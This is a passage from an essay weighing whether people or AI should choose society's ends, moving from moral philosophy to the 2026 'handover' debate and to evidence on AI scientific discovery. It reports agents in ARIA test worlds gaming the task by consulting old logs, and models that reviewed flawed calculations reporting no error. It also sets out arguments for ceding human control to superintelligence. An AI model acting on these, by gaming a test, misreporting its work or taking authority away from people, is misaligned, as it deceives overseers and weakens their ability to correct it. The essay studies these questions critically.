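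Immanuel Kant thought reason could also reject what a person proposes to do. In one of the tests in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a person takes the principle behind an action, imagines everybody acting on it, and asks whether the action would still make sense. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails the test. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and making one would not get anyone a loan.

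The philosopher Sasha Mudd brought this dispute into the debate about AI in October 2026. *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Mudd's essay of the same name, summarises her argument. She argues that the view of intelligence as only optimisation follows Hume and leaves people as passive clients of machines. She fears that people will lose confidence in "asking what ends deserve our allegiance in the first place" if machines constantly predict, nudge and serve them.

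In a November 2026 paper, she calls this tendency technocentrism. SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) reports her definition as, roughly, the habit of judging any intelligent activity by the quality of its output alone. By that standard, nothing is missing when a machine writes a perfect statement of the clinic's purpose and the board signs it, but Mudd would say that the board has done none of the thinking.

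Kant's view could also favour machines. If good reasons justify ends, a machine that reasons better than people might find better ends, and it seems a machine could run the false-promise test. Hume's view supports machine rule less in one respect, because if ends rest on what people feel, a machine has to consult people to learn them. Kant's requirement of autonomy, that people give themselves the principles they live by, keeps the choice with people. In a 1784 essay mentioned by SmarterArticles, Kant defined immaturity as being unable to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. By that definition, a board still uses its own understanding if it asks a machine for arguments, tests them and changes its mind, but not if it adopts the machine's conclusion unread.

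Downes disagrees with Mudd and fairly complains that she leaves out Hume's moral sense. Hume thought people could correct their feelings by taking a more general point of view than their own, so a follower of Hume can criticise an aim as cruel or petty. Mudd's fear about lost confidence is a prediction about behaviour, so it doesn't depend on either philosopher. There is little evidence on it so far. SmarterArticles cites a June 2026 study by the Boston Consulting Group in which about 90% of 70 senior executives mentioned overreliance on AI outputs that nobody had stress-tested. But this records what executives worry about, and it concerns checking answers more than choosing aims.

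### Choices with no best answer

Mudd's argument assumes that some ends are better justified than others. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options *on a par*.

The argument begins with small improvements. Someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy may judge neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better-paid law career would beat philosophy, and often it doesn't. The clinic's first two plans behave in the same way if reasonable people could set $w$ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, since the dividing line between them is at two-thirds. Now add 10 units to the health plan. The dividing line moves to about 0.78, which is still inside the range, so even the improved plan doesn't clearly beat the other one. The original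 plans can't have been equal, then. (Chang doesn't define parity by ranges of weights, but the pattern is the same.)

Chang argues that such options can be compared. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary bad painter. Suppose Talentlessi improves a little at a time until he matches Michelangelo. No single small step should turn a painter we can compare with Mozart into one we can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The claim about small steps is the weakest part of the argument, because it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. The philosopher John Broome prefers to say that "better" is vague in these cases.

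In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang holds that people can settle such cases by committing to one option, which gives them a reason for it that they didn't have before. A board that commits to reaching as many patients as possible then has a reason to hire and build accordingly. Chang applies the idea to AI in *Human in the Loop!* (2024), where she wants machines to bring people in at hard choices.

If Chang is right, more intelligence doesn't help with a hard choice, because there is no better option for a machine to find. The founder in Gans's example was also stuck between two options, but a trial sale narrowed the range of probabilities, whereas no trial will narrow the range of reasonable values for $w$. A machine could still toss a coin for the board, but on Chang's account the board would then have a plan without a reason to stand by it.

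But the argument covers only some choices of ends. It gives people no claim to a decision when they prefer the worse option. If a choice is hard only because people are ignorant, a wiser adviser could settle it. Some hard choices disappear when someone finds a new option, as the choice between the clinic's two plans did once telephone visits became possible. A machine that is good at finding options will therefore leave people fewer hard choices. If it also decides which choices count as hard, it will have a good deal of influence over those that remain.

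### Rules that people have agreed to

James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986, thought that a group has no ends of its own to get right. In *What Should Economists Do?* (1964), he attacked Robbins's definition of economics for turning the subject into a computing problem. A society has many members, each with their own ends, and Buchanan wanted economists to study how they reach agreement with each other.

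In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock separate the choice of rules from the choices people make under them. Card players can agree on the rules before the deal, though their interests will conflict once they see their cards. Similarly, people who don't know which side of future votes they will be on can often agree on how to vote. If $k$ members must consent to a decision, each person faces two expected costs. $E(k)$ is the cost of decisions that others impose, which falls as $k$ rises, and $D(k)$ is the cost of reaching agreement, which grows. The best rule for that person is the one that solves

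$$\min_{k}\; \big[E(k) + D(k)\big]$$

Suppose ten neighbours share a garden, and $k$ of them must agree to any decision. Let $E(k) = 100 - 10k$ be the expected cost of decisions imposed on people who didn't agree to them, and $D(k) = k^2$ the cost of bargaining. The total is lowest when five must agree. If AI negotiators halve the cost of bargaining, it is lowest when all ten must agree. So on Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, better machines can be a reason to require more people's consent, because they reduce the cost that was the main reason for not requiring everyone's.

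Buchanan held that rules bind people because they agreed to them, and that a wise ruler's decree can't replace that agreement. In a short note from 1982, *Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence*, he added that even an all-knowing designer couldn't work out in advance what a market would produce, because people don't have finished preferences beforehand and what they would choose doesn't exist until they choose. That seems too strong, since people's choices are often easy to predict, but predicting that someone would consent doesn't remove the need to ask them. A surgeon who is sure that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to get the patient's consent.

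Hardly anybody has agreed to the constitution they live under, and requiring unanimity favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement. Under such a rule, a slave-owner could have vetoed abolition. Buchanan's argument also allows people to let a machine choose their ends, provided they all agree. If every patient wanted a machine to set $w$, he would have no ground for objecting. His argument is about who may make that decision, and on his argument a company would be wrong to make it for everyone else.

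### Somebody to answer for the decision

Peter Klein reserved both ends and responsibility for people, but a change in the law could make machines legally responsible too. Some people propose giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned against this in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and other experts on 30 October. He said it would risk "obscuring human responsibility" and leave those who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (English wording from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). If the clinic's scheduling system were a legal person, for example, an injured patient might have to sue a defendant that owned nothing.

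The pope also said that people must never delegate certain decisions. He gave the example of a person who may become a mere data point on a target list or in a border control database. Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, he said, must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". Requiring oversight is a weaker standard than forbidding delegation, because an officer who reviews a machine's list of suspects is overseeing the decision even if the machine also chose the criteria for suspicion. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) quotes his demand for institutions that would let people examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

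Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that saying an AI system "decided" something draws attention away from the companies and authorities that built, bought or deployed it. Rehak also denies that AI systems are agents, partly because their purposes come from outside. This view is harder to maintain now that some systems pick their own research questions, but the point about responsibility doesn't depend on it, because an organisation that lets a machine choose its own aims has still chosen to do so.

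Accountability requires somebody to answer for a decision, but that person need not have made it. Ministers answer for decisions by officials they have never met. A firm could therefore let a machine choose aims and promise to pay for any harm. But people judge harm against some standard, and here the machine has chosen the standard. If it sets $w$ so low that 120 routine patients go untreated, nothing has gone wrong by that standard. The patients have grounds for complaint only if somebody outside the machine keeps a standard to judge it by.

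### The case for handing over the choice

People have often chosen their ends badly. Societies kept slaves and denied women the vote, and most of those in charge were confident they were right. Self-determination did little for the people they mistreated, who had no part in it. All four arguments for keeping ends with people are strongest when the people who set the ends also live with them, but children, foreigners and future generations live with ends that others set.

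In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people should not fix their present moral beliefs in a very powerful machine. Past generations held beliefs that now look terrible, so some of ours are probably wrong too, and we don't know which. He proposed *indirect normativity* instead, in which people specify a method for working out what is worth pursuing and the machine applies it. He supported this with a principle of deference: if a superintelligence understands a question better than people do, its answer is more likely to be true, so people should rely on it where they can.

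The best-known version is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The machine estimates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It acts where those wishes agree and holds back where they conflict. Suppose one member of the clinic's board sets $w$ at 0.5 and another at 0.8, so they favour different plans. The machine works out that the first member doesn't realise how often routine visits catch something serious, and would move to 0.8 if they learned this. The plan that sees most patients then wins by 356 to 344. If reflection would instead move the two members to 0.4 and 1, they would still disagree, and the procedure would give no answer.

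Bostrom also considers telling the machine to do whatever is morally right, if there is such a thing. That might demand more sacrifice than people could accept, so he suggests a compromise in which the machine uses people's extrapolated wishes to choose among morally permissible actions.

These proposals are consistent with Goldfarb's point that machines must learn from people what people want. They also avoid part of the regress of searches, because nobody has to write down the final measure. But people still have to choose the procedure, including whose wishes count and how far to idealise them. A sufficiently idealised board might want things that the real board would find appalling, and the real board would struggle to tell whether the machine was mistaken or was right for reasons they couldn't follow. One possible safeguard Bostrom lists is for people to review the machine's plans before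 they take effect.

A wiser machine could also just give advice. It could tell the first board member about routine visits and leave her to change her mind, which answers much of the worry about ignorance and also satisfies Kant and Buchanan. But people sometimes ignore good advice or take too long over it, and defenders of a handover think this could do great harm. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes their argument that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Their usual example is the self-driving car. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars halved that number, each year of delay would mean about 20,000 more deaths.

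This is a powerful argument for letting machines drive, but it mostly concerns means, because nearly everyone already wants fewer deaths. The choice of ends matters when switching to machines also changes who dies. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, while machines would kill 20 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Machines would save 50 lives overall, but 10 more pedestrians would die, and we can't tell from the figures whether that is acceptable.

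IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that machines should answer factual questions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, and people should settle conflicts of value, such as what immigration policy to have. A reader, Keith Douglas, asked whether we would reject out of hand a claim that a system is better at some ethical matter. Schneier's distinction doesn't answer his question, because it assumes that questions of value have no better and worse answers. If some do, keeping the decision with people will sometimes lead to a worse decision, and those who defend doing so have to argue that self-government is worth accepting that.

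Letting people set the ends, even if machines might choose better ones, is easier to defend where people can correct their mistakes. Abolition took far too long, but it came about partly because enslaved people and their allies could resist and argue. If nobody could challenge a machine's ends, people might have no way to fix the errors in them, even if the machine started from better values.

### The dispute of November 2026

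Some people who build AI expect humanity to hand control to machines. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI company who thinks a machine, hopefully a benevolent one, will rule humanity permanently. He told her he would prefer a different outcome but feared extinction more. Teslo adds that many people she has met in San Francisco consider such rule one of the better outcomes.

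People can expect AI to sideline humans without wanting it to. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard and presents his own views rather than the company's. He said in the lecture that people share the expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball rejects this view, and points out that today's AI has caused much less unemployment than people who hold it would once have predicted. That is weak evidence about who will set the ends, since people can keep their jobs and lose their say over what the work is for. He admits that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones,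 many basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that a stronger view had spread inside Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that superintelligent systems will end up with authority over people, and that in many cases this would be right, provided the transfer is safe. Mills doesn't say how many employees hold this view. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", though neither had named Anthropic.

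Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

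Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wanted democratic institutions to keep authority over AI, and said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society, which he opposes, with AI that completes a task from beginning to end. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) lists his examples of such tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He said that giving AI more freedom in these tasks would in many cases save lives, but that he would slow or stop some uses, such as AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

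He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with him. Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" earlier that month, and Castro suggests that the executives may be closer in their views than they sound. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

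The two accounts are compatible, because employees can believe something that their chief executive rejects. The phrase "free will" also exaggerated the disagreement, since the reported view was about decision-making power. Amodei's distinction is useful and roughly matches the one between choosing ends and choosing means, but it is less clear where some of his own examples belong. An AI that distributes an economy's resources by its own idea of merit is governing, wherever its values come from. Even designing a cancer drug involves a choice of ends when a longer life comes with worse side effects, and a company that lets an AI do the whole job has to say who makes that choice. Many delegated tasks might also together amount to a kind of government that nobody voted for.

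### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has designed a form of government around the separation of ends from means. He calls it *futarchy*, and sums it up as "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), democracy keeps the choice of ends and speculators judge the means. A policy passes through these steps:

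1. Elected representatives define national welfare, $W$, as a number that officials can calculate afterwards.
2. Somebody proposes a policy.
3. Speculators trade two assets that will each pay out in proportion to $W$. Trades in the first count only if the policy becomes law, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't. Traders get their money back on whichever set doesn't count.
4. If the first price is clearly higher than the second, the policy becomes law.
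5. Officials later measure $W$ and pay whoever holds the asset that counted.

The rule is to adopt policy $A$ when

$$E[W \mid A] > E[W \mid \text{not } A]$$

by some margin. Suppose $W$ runs from 0 to 100 and each asset pays a dollar per point. If the first trades at \$62 and the second at \$58, the policy passes. A trader who thinks welfare would reach 66 under the policy buys the first asset at \$62 and expects to gain \$4. Someone who knows about a flaw in the policy can profit by selling. The prices collect scattered knowledge much as the price of tin did in Hayek's account.

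The prices can mislead because they estimate how well a country does when it adopts a policy, which can differ from the policy's effect. If governments create public holidays only in good years, the first price will be higher even if holidays do nothing for welfare. The problem is smaller if the prices alone determine the decision, at a time fixed in advance.

Futarchy would work well with very capable machines, which could do nearly all the trading and propose most of the policies while people kept the vote on $W$.

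People often learn what they value by seeing what they would have to give up for it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials can't rank their values in the abstract. They find out how much of one thing they would give up for another by comparing actual policies, so they choose values and policies together. John Dewey made a similar point in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) with Charles Lamb's story of people who discover roast pork when a house burns down, and then burn down a house whenever they want more. Their mistake is to value the pork without considering what they have to destroy to get it.

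A defender of futarchy can reply that houses belong in $W$ too, and that voters should include every harm they care about. But they also have to give each harm a weight, often before they have seen a case. Suppose the clinic's patients vote to set $w$ at 0.5, and the traders predict the results of both plans correctly. The plan with the most health wins by 320 to 305, and the clinic turns away 120 routine patients. After seeing this, the voters decide that $w$ should have been 1, which would have favoured the other plan by 390 to 360.

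One remedy could be to define $W$ as the score that citizens give a policy ten years later, so that traders would bet on what people will come to value. This is close to Yudkowsky's proposal, except that it uses real future opinions instead of imagined ones. But it would also reward policies that raise the score by lowering people's expectations.

It would be better to alternate between voting and betting. Before a vote on $w$, the markets could forecast which plan each value would lead to and whom it would leave untreated. The voters could then choose a weight, see the result and vote again the next year. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve worked this way, revising their specifications after each experiment. Futarchy survives the objection in this form, although voting on values and betting on beliefs become two parts of one repeated process. This process offers little protection when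 the first attempt can't be undone. If the clinic had sold the building where it saw routine patients, the voters would have learned what they valued too late to act on it.

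## Evidence on whether AI can find new questions and theories

Patients who reset $w$ after seeing its effects are revising a framework, and so are scientists who replace one question or theory with another. Science is a good place to look for AI systems revising frameworks, because journals record who asked a question and when, and other scientists can often check the answer. In 2026, AI systems answered many famous questions, but people had asked nearly all of them.

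### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Chinese newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes the proposal. Hassabis has also asked whether a machine that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented the game. Inventing Go would mean choosing a framework rather than optimising within one, as a player does.

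The computer scientist David Harel and four co-authors have worked out a procedure for such a test:

1. Developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and collects everything that scientists knew before it, leaving out anything later.
3. The testing team tells the system which unsolved problems the scientists of the time faced.
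4. The system may ask for experimental data, and experts supply them if the experiment was possible at the time.
5. The run ends when the system announces an answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The fourth step addresses a weakness of the thought experiment about a model trained on everything published by 1633, which could draw on texts but could not make observations. But the third step gives the system a lot of help, because the committee chooses a problem that it knows has a solution. Harel and his co-authors warn against hints, yet one of their own examples asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905. It is a consequence of Einstein's theory, so the question contains part of the answer.

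Hassabis's 1911 cutoff has a similar problem. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, retraces how Einstein got to general relativity. In 1907 Einstein was writing a review article, which meant checking that each established branch of physics fitted his new account of space and time. As he finished it, he had what he later called his happiest thought, that acceleration mimics gravity. He published the idea that year and returned to it in 1911, so it would be in the model's training data. Much of the remaining work was finding the right mathematics, which took until 1915 partly because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations in 1913 but mistakenly rejected them. A model that passed the test would have done something extraordinary, but Einstein would already have chosen its problem and supplied one of the main ideas.

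Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that a language model could take the earlier step. He separates deduction (working out what follows from assumptions) and induction (finding patterns in data) from *abduction* (inventing an explanation for something puzzling). He thinks language models are good at the first two and "structurally incapable" of the third. His best evidence is that physicists had almost no reason in their data to want a new theory of gravity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight and its resistance to being pushed depend on the same mass. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce.

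This objection is sound for a machine that selects theories only by how well they fit the data. But Einstein was also dissatisfied with Newton's theory because it has gravity act instantly across empty space, whereas electricity and magnetism work through fields. Zahavy grants that an AI searching the scientific literature for contradictions could plausibly find one like this. So he accepts that machines could detect the problem, which many people would call the most human part, but not that they could choose the axioms that would solve it. He also suggests that models able to simulate the physical world could supply this missing ability, so his limit, like Felin and Holweg's, applies to systems that only process text.

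### Models that have read only old text

Researchers have started building models of the kind Hassabis described. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla's prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and some observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the light quantum, but the model did not develop it. According to 张, the model failed most of the time and often just imitated the phrasing of old books.

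Hla picked the observations that turned out to matter, so a person had already done part of the work of choosing the framework. A physicist in 1900 had to guess which few of thousands of unexplained facts were worth years of work.

*GPT-1905*, which Hla wrote under the name mhla, describes another model, trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers printed before 1905. That period includes Max Planck's early work but not special relativity. Hla's models with the 1900 and 1905 cutoffs each have about 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A larger model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

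According to Felin and Holweg's figures, a language model from early 2024 had trained on 50 times as much text as talkie-1930 and 325 times as much as GPT-1905. Old text is also poor training material when machines transcribe it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

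To see how far such models can go beyond what they have read, the team showed them a few short computer programs and asked for new ones. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. The best was a decoder for a simple cipher, which the model wrote by changing a plus to a minus in the encoding program. This is a real generalisation for a system that has never read about digital computers, but it is far from a new theory. Levine and colleagues also propose testing whether their models can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They had not reported a result by April 2026.

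Later text can also get into the training data by accident. An earlier version of talkie could identify the US president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can give details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) traces one leak to series that began before 1913 and whose later volumes got past the date filter. A model may also absorb later attitudes, which are much harder to detect than later facts. Hla had the same problem with leaks. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a cleaner version, built because the standard one was trained on some text from after 1900. Talkie's conversational training also relied on a 2026 model to grade its replies.

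Because of these two weaknesses, we could not have learned much so far from either a success or a failure. The models are too small for their failures to show much about what a larger one would do, and a model that succeeds might only be remembering later text that leaked into its training data. Larger models would fix the first weakness, but *A Language Model from 1913* predicts that leaks will become a bigger problem as the collections of text grow.

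### Reasoning inside unfamiliar physics

Another way to rule out memory is to test models on physics that isn't true. Researchers reported such a test of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026. Each model had to infer a rule from observations, state it as a law, use it to make predictions and review its own work, with a fresh session for each stage. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance.

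The tests used three imaginary worlds. In the first, force equalled mass times velocity rather than mass times acceleration. The second followed Aristotle's mechanics, in which things move only while something pushes them. The third, called Decay World, had made-up laws in four areas of physics. The models passed 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in the third.

In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics halfway through a calculation. A hypothetical case in the first world, where force equals mass times velocity, illustrates this kind of error. Suppose a steady force pushes a cart that starts from rest. The cart moves at a constant speed, so pushing it for twice as long takes it twice as far. Under Newton's laws, the cart would speed up, and pushing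 it for twice as long would take it four times as far. A model that answers "four times" is right that the distance increases but wrong about how much. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model reviewed its work and reported none.

Anyone who proposes a new theory has to calculate within it without reverting to the old one, so this weakness matters for framework choice. But the researchers chose all three frameworks, so a model could pass without identifying any doubtful law on its own. The success rate is also uncertain, since six passes in 15 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 68%. Developers have since released stronger models than the three tested.

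The grading also needs care because AI judges marked the answers, and judges that were reliable in one world were not always reliable in another. Ordinary physics tests have similar problems. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers that six widely used tests had marked wrong, and found that only 12 contained a real physics error by the model. Scores as low as 30% rose to as high as 94% after the researchers fixed the faulty questions. This suggests that AI is better at solving physics problems set by someone else than many published scores indicate.

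But a system may predict well without finding the underlying law. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system.

Systems that can run experiments should do better at this, and ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, has built simulated worlds with hidden rules to test whether they do. An early lesson was that agents with access to old logs or shared folders sometimes cheated by looking up previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. The testers wrote the hidden rules and the scoring, so there is always a rule to find, and someone has already decided that it's worth finding.

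### New equations and new mathematics

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics by how much of the framework they change. Some are new solutions or predictions, some are new equations, and a few introduce a new mathematical language, as calculus and field theory did. AI has made many new predictions, including about protein folding and the weather. It has also produced some new equations, such as a formula for how concentrated dark matter is. Shalyt and colleagues give no example of AI introducing a new mathematical language and put a question mark in that category.

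Shalyt and colleagues also describe a trend in the wrong direction, away from explicit formulas. Early programs of the 1980s, such as BACON, looked for such formulas in data, whereas the most celebrated recent systems predict with great accuracy but offer none. They compare these systems to ancient astronomers who could forecast eclipses without knowing about gravity. If the trend continues, AI may become superb at prediction but never propose a rival to the standard theories of physics.

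The question mark is weak evidence of a limit on AI, because physicists have introduced only a handful of new mathematical languages in more than three centuries. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to people's incentives, not to a law of nature. They say developers have built AI that makes accurate predictions because such predictions are useful straight away.

In two physics results from AI systems that work with language, people had already narrowed the question considerably. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents called Denario. Researchers asked it for the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of physically impossible behaviour. Denario found them on its own, but the researchers had told it to look for symmetries. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a result about how particles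 scatter. Anthropic (2026) observes that people had identified the problem, while the model simplified complicated expressions and generalised them. The main finding, that a certain quantity is not zero, would have been interesting without the model's formula.

Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, concludes that the scientist's role can now shrink largely to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Jimenez and colleagues see a larger role for people. They say that AI is superb at exploring what Kauffman calls the "adjacent possible", everything that existing knowledge puts within reach, while scientists at their best create new possibilities. They add that the adjacent possible may account for the overwhelming majority of published papers. If so, most scientists rarely choose a new framework either.

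### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics has produced by far the strongest results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

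*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made headway on roughly one in eleven. A mathematician who can work on only one hard problem a year has to judge which one they are likely to solve. A model that attempts all the problems doesn't need that judgment, because the attempts show which ones are tractable. The attempts don't show which problems are important, but people had already decided that when they put them on the list.

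*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The analysis also checked whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may need only one lucky construction. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

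This is strong evidence that machines can solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not. The figure of 32 is little evidence of whether machines can ask good questions, however, because a ranking by mentions contains only problems that people have already discussed at length. If a model had asked a brilliant new question in August, the question would have had almost no mentions by December and would not have been counted.

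The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows how much people's choices can shape such a result. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$. One solution is $x = 3$, $y = 5$. The tangent there meets the curve again at $x = 1.29$, $y = 0.383$, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating steps like this produces infinitely many solutions. For this curve, one starting point generates every solution in fractions, up to the sign of $y$, so its *rank* is 1. Other curves need more starting points, and nobody knows whether there is a limit to how many.

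Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of a known elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. People chose the quantity to maximise, and Elkies had worked out which kinds of curve to search. AI improved the search within that framework. The new record doesn't settle whether rank has an upper limit, because no list of records can prove that there is none.

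### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

Some of the proofs from November 2026 are too deep to describe as a faster search along a known path. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discusses one that first Anthropic and then OpenAI released. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the *determinant* is $ad - bc$ and the *permanent* is $ad + bc$. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for every way of taking one entry from each row and column. A 20 × 20 table has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a short cut of only a few thousand steps. The AI systems proved that no comparable short cut exists for the permanent, a result written as VP ≠ VNP.

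Leslie Valiant defined the classes VP and VNP in the late 1970s. His definitions turned a vague puzzle about why permanents are hard to compute into an exact statement that somebody could prove. The framework was chosen by a person, Valiant, about 47 years before the proof.

The same holds for two problems in optimisation that AI solved a day later. Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems of the field in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best point in a region with flat sides, such as the set of timetables that an airline's fleet and crews allow. The first, which Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*, is the conjecture that one can get from any corner of such a region to any other along a fairly small number of edges. The AI found regions where this fails. For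 the second problem, the AI found an efficient algorithm whose number of steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

The two answers are more informative together. If some corners are a very long way apart along the edges, an algorithm that is always fast cannot work by walking from corner to corner, as the oldest standard method does. That rules out an approach many people had hoped would work. But the new algorithm need not use a new concept, because mathematicians have known since the 1980s how to go through the middle of the region.

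Within days of the announcements, Aaronson, Kalai and Huiberts were writing about answers to questions their fields had long wanted settled. People can see the importance of such answers immediately, but usually not that of a new concept, as Cao and Yang argued with their verifier gap. In early December 2026, the VP ≠ VNP proof was less than two weeks old. A proof checker can confirm that each of its steps is valid, but not whether a definition introduced in it will be useful for anything else.

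In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this a genuine conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions as it worked and did not simply try every possibility. It still combined ideas that were already in the mathematical literature, which Mullainathan contrasts with how Einstein brought together things that had seemed unrelated. This is an expert's testimony that a machine has changed the terms of a problem while solving it, much as Simon's architect did with the plans for a house. It counts against the claim that machines cannot choose any part of a framework, although Erdős had chosen the problem.

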